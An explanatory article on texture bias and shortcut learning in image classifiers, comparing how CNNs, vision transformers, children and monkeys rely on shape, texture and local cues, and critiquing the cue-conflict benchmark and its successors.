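# Texture bias and shortcut learning: how image models and people sort the same things by different cues

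## What a category is for an image classifier and for a person

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made a picture that combines the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People call the animal a cat, but a standard image classifier's top answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 64 per cent.

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns the name of a category. It can name ordinary photographs of cats and elephants correctly and still rely on different properties of the image than people do. These properties, such as outline, texture, colour and background, are called cues. Research on texture bias examines how much classifiers rely on surface pattern where people rely on shape. Research on shortcut learning is broader and covers any rule that works on the photographs a classifier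 learned from, and on others like them, but fails on other kinds of images.

### How a classifier learns its categories

Much of the evidence comes from classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people labeled. The commonly used version has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, including "tabby cat", "Indian elephant" and "black swan".

Training begins with a network whose millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, are random. The network receives a photograph and returns 1,000 probabilities, one per category. It is then given a penalty based on the probability p it assigned to the correct label, usually −log p. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the penalty is 0.69 if the network gives "tabby cat" a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if it gives 0.99. An optimisation procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty,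 and runs through the whole collection of photographs many times. The label applies to the whole photograph and doesn't indicate where the cat is or whether the ears, the fur or the sofa underneath should count, so the network can learn to use any cue that lowers the penalty.

Researchers test a trained network on photographs held back from training. They count how often its first answer matches the label (top-1 accuracy) or how often the label is among its first five answers (top-5 accuracy). ResNet-50, the network that mistook the cat for an elephant, has a top-1 accuracy of 76.1 per cent and a top-5 accuracy of 92.9 per cent. Because the held-back photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, these figures measure how well the learned rule works on new photographs from that source.

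ResNet-50 is a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters, often three by three pixels, across the whole image. Each filter responds wherever its own pattern occurs, such as an edge between dark and light. The next layer applies new filters to the map of these responses, so each of its units depends on a slightly larger patch of the image, and near the top a unit can depend on most of the picture. ResNet-50 then averages the last layer's responses over all positions and computes the category scores from the averages. For years the usual explanation for CNNs' success was that their layers combine edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis. The design of a CNN allows this but does not require it.

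A vision transformer (ViT), a design introduced in 2020, cuts the image into square patches, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position, and in every layer updates each patch with a weighted mixture of information from all the others. A patch showing an animal's ear and one showing its tail can therefore affect each other from the first layer on, whereas a CNN connects them only after many layers. This does not guarantee that the network will use the arrangement of distant parts, so experiments are needed to find out whether ViTs rely more on shape than CNNs do.

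### Texture and three meanings of shape

A texture is a surface pattern whose statistics are the same across a region. Two patches from an elephant's flank differ pixel by pixel but have about the same mixture of greys, wrinkles and spacings. A single bottle isn't a texture, because its statistics change from neck to base, but Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with bottles side by side as one.

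"Shape" covers at least three properties, and experiments that disturb one of them may leave another alone:

- Global shape is the overall form of an object, including its outline. In a cat it also takes in the contours inside the outline that show how the body is rounded.
- Local shape is the form of small parts and edges, such as the point of an ear.
- Configural shape is the arrangement of the parts relative to one another: ears above eyes, legs below the trunk.

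Cutting a photograph of a cat into a dozen large squares and shuffling them destroys the outline and the arrangement of the parts, but the ear is still pointed. Swapping the eyes and mouth inside an intact head changes the arrangement without changing the outline. A solid black silhouette keeps the outline but removes the fur.

### How people extend a name

A child can learn the word "spoon" without seeing a thousand labelled photographs. An adult says the word when a spoon is present, and the child has to work out which other things it covers. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones tested how children decide this. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You’re A Dog* describes the procedure with a three-year-old. The experimenter put a small U-shaped toy of blue wood on the table and said, "This is a dax." Of the seven toys that followed,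 some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some were made of cloth or sponge instead of wood, and some matched the first toy in size and texture but had a different shape. The experimenter held them up one at a time and asked whether each was a dax, or held up two and asked which one was.

Kucker, Samuelson, Smith and colleagues report in their review, *Reproducibility and a unifying explanation*, that by around the age of two, children systematically extended the name to the toy of the same shape rather than to toys that matched in material or size. Because the word was invented and the objects were unfamiliar, prior knowledge of the items could not affect the result. In a control condition, participants were asked which of the same objects were alike, without hearing a name, and they relied on shape less. This suggests that the preference has to do with what names refer to and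 is more than a general attraction to outlines.

Developmental psychologists call this preference the shape bias. The first experiment was weak evidence for it by today's standards, and Kucker and colleagues concede that its samples were too small and its statistical tests lacked power. The main evidence comes from the three decades of work that followed. The number of words a child produces predicts the strength of the bias better than age does, and when experimenters taught children the bias early, the children learned nouns faster outside the laboratory.

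If the shape bias is learned, it should vary with what people learn from, and it does. In *The origins of the shape bias*, Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues showed children a new solid object, named it, and offered three others, one matching it in shape, one in material and one in colour. Of 30 children in the United States, 60 per cent chose the shape match. Of 37 children of the Tsimane', a horticultural people in the Bolivian Amazon, 32 per cent chose it, about what random choice would produce, and 43 per cent chose the material match. The Tsimane' children probably understood the task, because in two further experiments only 7 and 10 per cent picked an object that had nothing in common with the first. The researchers suspect that people learn to rely on shape by living among manufactured goods, whose function determines their shape but not their colour or material. Their study could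 not separate that influence from those of language and custom.

The cues people use also depend on the kind of object. Two-year-olds learning English go by shape even when a new object has eyes or shoes that suggest an animal, while two-year-olds learning Japanese, according to Kucker and colleagues, go by both shape and texture for such objects. *Beyond the Shape of Things* notes that older children and adults who know what a thing is for put its function before its shape. Perhaps people use shape mainly as a first guess at what an unfamiliar name means.

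Two cautions apply when comparing these children with a neural network. First, the shape-matching toy in the standard task is an exact copy of a very simple form, so a child can succeed without analysing how parts fit together, as *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out. The dax experiment therefore doesn't show which of the three kinds of shape children use. (Later work, such as Augustine, Smith and Jones (2011), examined the shapes of parts and the relations among parts as separate factors.) Second, children in these studies extend a new name to new objects, whereas networks are usually tested on classifying familiar categories. This mismatch prompted Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) to re-examine the comparison in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*.

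### Rules that pass the test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) treats a trained network as a decision rule, meaning any rule that assigns a category to every possible image. It sorts these rules into nested sets.

The outermost set contains every possible rule, and most of these are useless. Inside it are the rules that label the training images correctly. Some of these overfit, meaning they depend on accidental features of those images and fail on new ones. A smaller set contains the rules that also work on new images from the same distribution, which are images produced and selected in the same way. The innermost set contains the intended solutions, which also work on out-of-distribution images, those that differ systematically from the training images. A shortcut is a rule in the third set but outside the innermost one, so it works on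 new images from the same distribution but fails when conditions change.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the stars and moons to other positions, so it had learned position. A CNN could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image. The shortcuts a network can learn therefore depend on its design as well as its data.

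Nothing in the training images marks shape as the right cue. The people who set the task decide that, and a rule counts as a shortcut only relative to what they wanted. Usually they want the model to do what a person would do, though in medicine they may hope for something better. Animals can learn shortcuts too. The same paper includes an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, until the experimenters discovered that the rats were smelling the paint.

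### Cows, grass and the content of a category

Suppose a classifier has to separate photographs with cows from photographs without them. In this invented example, grass appears in 950 of the 1,000 photographs with cows and in 50 of the 1,000 without.

If a training set has 1,000 photographs with cows and 1,000 without, and grass appears in 950 of the first group and 50 of the second, the rule "if there is grass, answer cow" is right 95 per cent of the time. The rule "if something is cow-shaped, answer cow" would also score 95 per cent if it missed 50 cows that are half hidden or cut off by the frame and mistook 50 horses and large dogs for cows. Both rules would score about the same on a test set drawn in the same way. On 200 photographs of beaches without grass, half of them with a cow, the grass rule would get only 100 right because it would never answer "cow", while the shape rule would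 get 190 right if it erred as often as before.

| Rule | Ordinary test set | Cows on the beach | All beach photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 95% | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Cow-shaped | 95% | 95 of 100 | 95% |

A rule that labels a photo "cow" whenever it contains grass misses every cow on a beach. If half the beach photos contain cows, the rule scores 50 per cent, no better than random guessing, and it is right about the other half only because they contain no grass. Studies of image backgrounds have found that real classifiers make the same kind of mistake. People also recognise objects faster in the places they expect them, but Geirhos and colleagues note that removing the context affects people's answers much less than classifiers'.

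The two rules differ in the content of the category "cow", meaning the properties by which a person or model decides membership, as distinct from the labels it gives on a test. Accuracy cannot reveal this content because it is a single count over photographs in which the cues nearly always occur together. If the two rules err independently, they disagree on about 190 photographs in an ordinary test set of 2,000, but each is right on 95 of those, so their totals are equal. If every cow stood on grass and the shape rule made no errors, the rules could agree on every photograph, and even comparing their individual answers would show no difference.

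More photographs of the same kind would not help. The useful ones are those in which the cues come apart, and even they have a limit, because a real network can combine cues. Let g be +1 if there is grass and −1 if there is none, let s be +1 or −1 for the presence or absence of a cow shape, and let a classifier answer "cow" whenever

w₁g + w₂s > 0,

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights it gives to grass and shape. For a cow on the beach the sum is w₂ − w₁, so the answer is "cow" exactly when shape has the larger weight. But a classifier with weights of 0.49 for grass and 0.51 for shape gives the same answer to every such photograph as one with weights of 0 and 1, which ignores grass altogether. Setting the cues against each other shows which one prevails. To learn whether the losing cue counts at all, an experimenter has to take the winning one away: with the shape information removed (s = 0),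 the first classifier falls back on grass, and the second has nothing left to go on.

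## Images whose shape and texture disagree

The cat with elephant skin is one of 1,280 images that Geirhos and colleagues made to find out which cue prevails when an object's shape and texture belong to different categories. They had first tried simpler pictures: 160 colour photographs of objects on a white background, versions of those photographs as greyscale images, black silhouettes and line drawings of the edges, and 48 pictures that showed only a texture. People and networks recognised nearly all the photographs, in colour or greyscale, and nearly all the textures. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was wider on the line drawings.

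A network could produce these results because it depends on texture, or merely because it was trained only on photographs and therefore fails on line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted images that look more like photographs and contain both shape and texture cues.

### Making the images

They used style transfer, a technique that Leon Gatys and colleagues introduced for repainting a photograph in the manner of another picture. It relies on a trained CNN to describe both images. Let F_ik be the response of the CNN's filter i at position k. For the photograph of the cat, the procedure keeps these responses position by position, which records roughly where each edge and part lies. For the elephant skin, it computes for every pair of filters i and j

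G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk,

where the sum runs over all positions. A large G_ij means that two filters, say one for fine wrinkles and one for grey, tend to respond in the same places, but the sum discards where those places are. What remains is a set of statistics for the whole picture, which is close to what "texture" means here. The procedure then adjusts the pixels of a new image, step by step, until its responses resemble the cat's and its sums resemble the elephant skin's.

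Geirhos and colleagues used sixteen categories: five kinds of animal (cat, dog, elephant, bear and bird), five kinds of vehicle (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). They combined every shape category with every texture category and made five images of each pair, for a total of 1,280 (16 × 16 × 5). They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. They also replaced any source photograph or texture that one of their four main networks misclassified. Otherwise, a network shown a cat with elephant skin might have answered "cat" only because it could not recognize elephant skin.

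### What people and networks answered

Ten people saw all the images in a darkened booth. Each image appeared for 200 or 300 milliseconds (Geirhos and colleagues give 300 in their main text and 200 in their appendix, where the timings add up to the stated length of a trial). A noise pattern then covered it for 200 milliseconds, and the participant had a second and a half to click on one of sixteen category icons. The noise leaves less time for later stages of human vision to send signals back to earlier ones, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. Participants read that they should click on the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks gave their usual 1,000 probabilities, which the researchers mapped to the same sixteen categories.

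An answer could match the shape, the texture or neither. The table covers only the answers that matched one of the two.

| Observer | Answers by shape | Answers by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks are CNNs trained on ImageNet. A much deeper CNN, a very wide one and a heavily compressed one also relied more on texture than on shape, as did one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. The texture bias was therefore not specific to ImageNet or to a single design.

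### Filled silhouettes, children and monkeys

The psychologists Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) reached a similar result the same year with cruder images. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, they filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object, so that a teapot had the dimples of a golf ball and a camel had zebra stripes. VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, gave the texture's category the higher probability for 23 images and the shape's for 17.

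The average hides a large difference between man-made objects, where shape won for 14 of 20, and animals, where it won for only 3 of 20. Baker and colleagues suggest several reasons. Texture is a better guide to leopards than to sofas, because a leopard's fur varies little while a sofa can have any upholstery. Animals also bend and turn, which makes their outlines less reliable. Another possibility is that the network never uses whole outlines, and man-made objects have more distinctive small parts.

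VGG-19's first answer matched the shape in 5 of the 40 images, the texture in 4, and neither in the other 31. For an airplane covered in otter fur, its top three answers were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". The score of 23 to 17 therefore needs care, because it often ranks two categories that both received very little probability.

People prefer shape to texture by the age of four at the latest. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, showed 240 of the original conflict images, mixed with ordinary photographs, to 52 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 and to three adults. Participants pointed to an icon on a printed sheet and could take as long as they liked. The youngest group, aged 4 to 6, went by shape in 88 per cent of the answers that matched either cue, and the highest share for any age group was about 97 per cent. Unlike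 the children who had to extend the name "dax", these children were identifying familiar things such as cats and clocks. Shape dominates in both tasks, which makes it less likely that the adults' 95.9 per cent reflects a habit peculiar to university students in a laboratory.

Monkeys appear to rely on shape less consistently than people do. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, trained two macaques to tell apart objects from ten categories and then tested them on the same set of images. When shape and texture agreed, the animals' accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.89, depending on the shape. For elephant shapes with chair textures, it fell to 0.14. If the test offered two choices, as the training did, guessing would have given 0.5, so the texture led them to the wrong answer. Results varied between pairings, and Zaidi and Kar conclude that macaques'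 reliance on shape depends on the context. Their report is a conference abstract on two animals and gives no overall score to compare with the human one. Still, it counts against assuming that all primates share a strong, uniform preference for shape.

### What the score measures

Researchers have since applied the same images and the same calculation to hundreds of models. If n_s is the number of images that a model assigns to the shape's category and n_t the number it assigns to the texture's category, then

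shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

The calculation leaves out images on which the model gave any other answer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that recognises very little can therefore have the same shape bias as one that recognises a cue in every image. A model that names the shape in 8 per cent of the images and the texture in 2 per cent has a shape bias of 8/10, or 0.8. A model that names the shape in 80 per cent and the texture in 20 per cent has the same shape bias, 80/100.

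The score can also rise even if the model gets no better at recognising shapes. Suppose a model names the shape in 20 images out of 100 and the texture in 60, which gives a shape bias of 0.25. If further training makes it name the texture in only 20 images, while it still names the shape in 20, its shape bias doubles to 0.5.

Real networks are close to the low-accuracy case. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs trained on ImageNet choose among all their labels, the first answer matched the shape in an average of 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent. For about three quarters of the images, it matched neither. The usual analysis partly hides this by considering only answers in the benchmark's categories. If a network's first three answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and rabbits are not among those categories, it gets credit for "cat".

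This is a sound objection to treating the score as a measure of how well a network recognises shapes. It weakens the original comparison less, because restricting the labels has little effect on ResNet-50's preference. Kim and colleagues obtained a shape bias of 0.19 for ResNet-50 with all labels allowed, against 0.22 with the restricted set. The difference is larger for some other models. A version of ResNet-50 trained to withstand strong deliberate disturbances of its input scored 0.90 with all labels and 0.74 with the restricted set.

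Even a perfectly measured shape bias would show only which cue a model follows when shape and texture conflict. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) distinguish this preference from reliance, which is how much accuracy a model loses on ordinary photographs without a given cue. They measured reliance by degrading one cue at a time and found that ResNet-50 depends more on local shape than on texture.

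### Texture behind the object

Style transfer changes the whole picture, so in the image of an airplane with a clock texture, pieces of clock cover the sky as well as the wings. Burgert and colleagues object that this favours texture in any network that pools evidence over positions, as ResNet-50 does when it averages its last layer. If the object fills a third of the frame, the other two thirds of the positions contribute evidence about texture but none about the object's shape.

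The objection can be tested by removing the texture from the background and leaving it on the object. Tartaglini and colleagues did this in several degrees, and the shape bias of every model they tested went up as the background texture became fainter. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 86 models in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They masked out the background texture and used a version of the score that corrects for how well each model recognises shapes. The scores rose consistently and substantially. Standard networks gained about as much from the masking as other networks had gained from training on pictures with misleading textures.

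A figure such as 22 per cent therefore depends on the set of images as well as on ResNet-50. Doshi and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the score is confounded, since the object's shape was the same before and after. But a plain background makes the outline stand out as well as removing texture, so the rise may not come only from the weaker texture signal.

The background does not explain the difference between people and networks. People saw the same flooded images and classified them by shape nearly every time. Geirhos and colleagues also ran a version with filled silhouettes on white, much like Baker and colleagues' images, and found that the networks' texture bias was weaker than in the main experiment, while people still favoured shape. The background therefore affects the size of the gap, but probably not its direction.

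### Small shapes inside the texture

A second objection is that networks that "chose texture" may have been responding to parts of objects or to colour. An elephant's skin is a texture in the strict sense, but bottles, chairs and clocks often have no characteristic surface. For such objects, Geirhos and colleagues mostly used pictures of many of them side by side, and eleven of their sixteen categories are man-made. A picture of many bottles counts as a texture, but it still shows the shape of the bottle necks. Burgert and colleagues point to an image that blends the shape of a boat with a chair texture, in which parts of chairs remain visible. They add that the blended image also takes on the colours of the texture source.

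Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged that their textures can contain local shapes, and Kim and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the answers of many networks. They ranked the categories by how often networks recognised them from each cue in the conflict images, then compared these rankings with those for silhouettes and edge drawings, which show only shape. If style transfer separated the cues cleanly, the shape ranking should correlate with the rankings for both kinds of picture, and the texture ranking with neither. The shape ranking correlated mainly with the one for edge drawings, and the texture ranking showed some correlation with those for the shape pictures. This suggests that shape leaks into the texture, though a correlation across categories could also arise if some categories are easier to recognise in every form.

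Baker and colleagues also tested networks on 20 glass figurines, which have the shape of an otter or a piano but the surface of glass. VGG-19's first answer was never right, and many of its wrong answers were glass or metal kitchenware. Its first answer was also wrong for all 40 outline drawings, and "envelope" was among its top two answers for 14 of them, perhaps because a photographed envelope is also white with thin dark lines. It did recognise some black silhouettes, which have no surface pattern, so texture could not be its only cue.

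Baker and colleagues then changed the silhouettes in two ways. When they disrupted the overall form but kept the local features, human accuracy fell to 28 per cent, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the contour locally but left the overall form intact, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. They conclude that networks of this kind use local shape but have no access to global shape.

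The conflict images show that standard CNNs rely more on cues in small regions, including surface pattern, colour and the forms of small parts, than on the object's overall form. They cannot show that surface pattern in particular is responsible, because the images never separate it from the other local cues.

### Whether people can read the texture

The human score of 95.9 per cent has been less controversial than the networks' scores, but the response screen may have raised it. Participants answered by choosing from sixteen small silhouettes. Tartaglini and colleagues first suggested that participants often noticed both categories and, with no instruction about which to report, picked the icon that resembled what they had just seen. Burgert and colleagues repeat the objection. Huber and colleagues' study of children does not rule this out, because the children also pointed to icons.

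Geirhos and colleagues ran a control that bears on whether the icons led people to choose shape. They told ten more participants to ignore the textures and report the shape, and the answers were almost the same as under neutral instructions. They told another ten to ignore the shape and report the texture, and this group still showed a substantial shape bias. If the icons had only settled a free choice between two equally visible categories, the explicit instruction should have reversed the result. But these participants used the same icons, and they may have kept choosing shape because they could not make out the textures.

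Kim and colleagues found that this was often so. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture category of conflict images. Accuracy was 78 per cent for shapes and 42 per cent for textures. They also measured agreement among the participants with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P is the share of pairs of participants who give the same answer to an image and P_e the share that would do so by chance. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people used all sixteen categories equally often, P_e would be 1/16, and a kappa of 0.29 would mean that two people named the same texture about a third of the time. The fault lies in the blending, since people had recognised nearly all the original texture pictures. Style transfer offers no control over how clearly each source comes through, and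 sometimes it is the shape that disappears, as in a keyboard covered with elephant skin.

A rough calculation shows how much of the human preference these unclear textures could explain. Suppose people reported whichever cue they recognised and chose at random when they recognised both. With recognition rates of 78 and 42 per cent, and assuming that recognising one cue does not affect the chance of recognising the other, they would recognise both in 33 per cent of the images, only the shape in 45 per cent and only the texture in 9 per cent. Their answers would follow the shape in 62 per cent of all images and the texture in 26 per cent, which gives a shape bias of 0.71 in people with no preference. The observed bias of 0.96 is well above that, so the rest must come from a real preference for shape, perhaps with some help from the icons. Repeating the experiment with written category names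 would separate these two effects. Burgert and colleagues did use written names when they tested people, but on images without conflicting cues.

### Testing each cue in its own image

Kim and colleagues propose replacing the conflict images with REFINED-BIAS, a benchmark that tests shape and texture in separate images. Ten of its 20 categories, such as clock and hourglass, are easiest to recognise by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, by texture. To make a shape image, they cut out the object, blur its interior and draw the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they take patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearrange them. Each category has 300 images, for a total of 6,000. People identified 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80 respectively.

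The score is different too. A network ranks all its labels for each image, and if r_i is the rank of the correct label for image i, its sensitivity to the cue is

(1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i

over the N images of that kind. A correct first answer counts 1, a correct label in second place counts 1/2, and one in hundredth place counts 1/100. Shape and texture each get their own score, so a network can be good at both or bad at both. The table sets some of Kim and colleagues' results beside the shape bias that they measured on the old images with the restricted labels.

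| Network | Shape bias on conflict images | Sensitivity to shape | Sensitivity to texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 6.5% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| VGG-16 | 11.3% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| AlexNet | 26.4% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, trained against strong disturbances | 73.8% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

BagNet-9 is a useful check because its design prevents it from relating anything more than nine pixels apart. It should therefore be nearly unable to recognise shapes, and its result on the new benchmark matches this. The other rows show why a ratio alone is misleading. AlexNet looks slightly more shape-based than ResNet-50 on the conflict images, but it is much worse at recognising shapes. Its shape bias of 26.4 per cent is also well below the 42.9 per cent in the original study, perhaps because the two groups used separately trained copies. The network in the last row has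 more than three times the shape bias of the standard ResNet-50 but recognises shapes less well. Its shape bias is high because the score on the old images rises when a network loses texture information.

The choice of benchmark also affects how shape preference appears to relate to accuracy. Using the conflict images, Kim and colleagues found that models with a stronger preference for shape had lower ImageNet accuracy when the models shared a design but were trained differently, and higher accuracy when their designs differed. Using their own images, they found that a stronger preference for shape went with higher accuracy in both comparisons.

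REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its shape images are white contours on black, which are as unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs as the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues abandoned. Kim and colleagues reply that CNNs' first answers are right for 46 per cent of these images, which shows that the images are usable, but the unfamiliar style may still lower accuracy. The test also uses different categories for shape (such as hourglasses) and texture (such as strawberries), so the balance between a network's two scores depends on which categories the researchers picked. When they included less distinctive categories, most of the differences between training methods were no longer statistically significant.

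Their main evidence that the new scores are correct is also somewhat circular. They assumed that certain kinds of training make networks rely more on shape, then counted the scores' agreement with that assumption as evidence for the benchmark. Doshi and colleagues found that one of those methods, training with misleading textures, barely improved networks' ability to recognise objects from the arrangement of their parts, which gives reason to doubt the assumption.

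The benchmark does not overturn the original result for ResNet-50 either. The model's nearly equal scores of 0.56 and 0.57 mean that it recognises hourglasses from their contours about as well as strawberries from their surface. It can do both and still label a cat with an elephant's skin "Indian elephant".

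## Images with a cue removed or an object's parts rearranged

Besides setting cues against each other, researchers remove one cue from ordinary pictures and count the extra mistakes, or rearrange an object's parts. In an early study, researchers instead built a network that could not use the arrangement of parts and measured how well it did on ordinary photographs.

### Networks that classify from small patches

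*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes networks called BagNets, named after "bag of words" programs, which count the words in a text and ignore their order. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which one-by-one filters replace many of the three-by-three filters. A one-by-one filter works on a single position, so it does not widen the area of the image that a unit depends on. Even at the top of the network, each unit depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide.

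From each patch p_k the network computes a list of 2,048 numbers, f(p_k). It multiplies this list by the weights w_c for category c and averages the results over all N patches:

E_c = (1/N) Σ_k w_c · f(p_k).

The answer is the category with the largest E_c. Because E_c is an average over patches, a patch's position in the picture does not matter. One patch also cannot change what another contributes. A picture of five separate wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle, because the network does not measure whether a frame connects the wheels.

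Doshi and colleagues list the top-1 accuracies of the three versions, which the table sets beside that of the standard ResNet-50.

| Network | Width of patch | Share of the picture in one patch | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 0.2% | 41.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 0.6% | 55.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 2.2% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | most of it | 76.1% |

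By the more lenient top-5 measure, BagNet-17 reaches 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet. BagNet-33 reaches 87.6 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent for ResNet-50. A model can therefore solve most of the ImageNet test without using any information about how an object's parts fit together.

The model adds up the evidence from the patches, so Brendel and Bethge could look up which patches counted most for each category. For the tench, a large fish, these were often patches of fingers against a greenish background, since anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The model identified book jackets by their lettering, so it confused them with T-shirts and websites. It identified grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck. It labelled one picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some green cucumber pieces looked like an apple's. Few of these cues are textures in the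 strict sense, since fingers, letters and collars are small shapes.

A BagNet shows that a local strategy can work, but an ordinary CNN might use a different one. Brendel and Bethge tested this by generating scrambled pictures that kept a photograph's filter statistics but lost its layout. They used the same kind of sums that style transfer takes from the elephant skin. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, while people found many of the pictures very hard to recognise. The method favours VGG-16 somewhat, because the pictures preserve the statistics that such a network's own filters compute. It also fails to produce usable pictures for ResNets, and nobody fully understood why at the time.

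Their other test works on any network. They blanked out squares of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the evidence lost by blanking all the squares equals the sum of the individual losses, provided the squares are further apart than the width of a patch. This was nearly true of VGG-16 once the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart, so a BagNet describes that network well. It describes ResNet-50 less well, because deeper and more accurate networks departed further from the sum, which shows that they combine information over larger distances.

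### Removing texture, colour or layout

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy people and networks lose when a picture lacks one cue. They took 50 photographs in each of sixteen categories and made four altered versions of each:

- For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. It smooths fur and wrinkles but keeps sharp edges.
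- For colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.
- For global shape, they cut it into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- For local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.

Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. They then chose a category from written names instead of silhouette icons, or pressed a button marked "not clear". The table gives each observer's accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of its accuracy on the unaltered ones.

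| Observer | Texture smoothed | Colour removed | Coarse shuffling | Fine shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 100 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 92 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 95 | 94 | 62 |
| EfficientNet | 89 | 99 | 87 | 24 |
| ViT | 92 | 98 | 93 | 64 |
| CLIP | 95 | 98 | 96 | 76 |

The first ResNet-50 loses a fifth of its accuracy without fine texture and nearly three quarters when fine shuffling breaks up the parts of the object. Fine shuffling leaves the texture inside the tiles intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should still have done well. Burgert and colleagues therefore conclude that CNNs depend on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They also found that this dependence varies a good deal between networks. The second ResNet-50, which has the same design but a newer training recipe, keeps more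 than twice as much accuracy under fine shuffling. EfficientNet, another CNN, does even worse than the first ResNet-50. CLIP, a vision transformer that learned by matching pictures with their captions, loses accuracy in almost the same pattern as people do.

The conclusion about local shape depends on how thoroughly each alteration removes its cue, and Burgert and colleagues' own measurements show that the removals were unequal. They scored texture by the amount of fine variation in brightness, and shape by how well edges matched those of the original. An unaltered picture scores 1 on both. The bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture, while fine shuffling left 0.18 of the shape, so a network that relied equally on both cues could still do worse on the shuffled images. A stronger blur reduced texture to 0.35 but also lowered the shape score to 0.66, so texture is hard to remove without also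 removing shape. Some textures are also hardly fine detail. A zebra's stripes, for example, have sharp edges, which the bilateral filter is designed to keep.

Shuffling also creates false edges where tiles meet and cuts through surface patterns. This would affect even a BagNet, a network that uses only small patches and ignores their positions. In a tile 37 pixels wide, a patch 17 pixels wide avoids the seams in only 21 of 37 positions in each direction, or about 32 per cent of all positions. For patches 33 pixels wide, the figure is about 2 per cent. A BagNet would therefore receive mostly damaged patches from the finely shuffled pictures, and part of ResNet-50's loss may come from the seams. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both that some cues remain and that cutting creates artefacts.

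The choice of photographs may also matter. Most were among those that a trained ResNet-50 classified most confidently, so they probably contain several cues that agree. When cues are redundant, removing one has little effect on classification, whichever cue the network normally uses.

Burgert and colleagues found further support for their view when they suppressed two cues at once. Networks did best when shape remained, worse with texture and very badly with colour. The "shape only" pictures must still have contained some texture, but it seems unlikely that this remnant helped the networks more than intact texture did. A standard CNN's accuracy on everyday photographs therefore probably depends more on small shapes than on fine surface detail.

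These results are consistent with the cat that was classified as an elephant, because relying on a cue is different from preferring it when cues conflict. The suppression study revises the description of the local cue, which the conflict images had left open. However, Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference, argues that purely feed-forward CNNs, which pass information in one direction only, are texture-biased by design and that more data will not change this. The difference between the two ResNet-50s in the table is hard to reconcile with that view, at least for reliance on small features.

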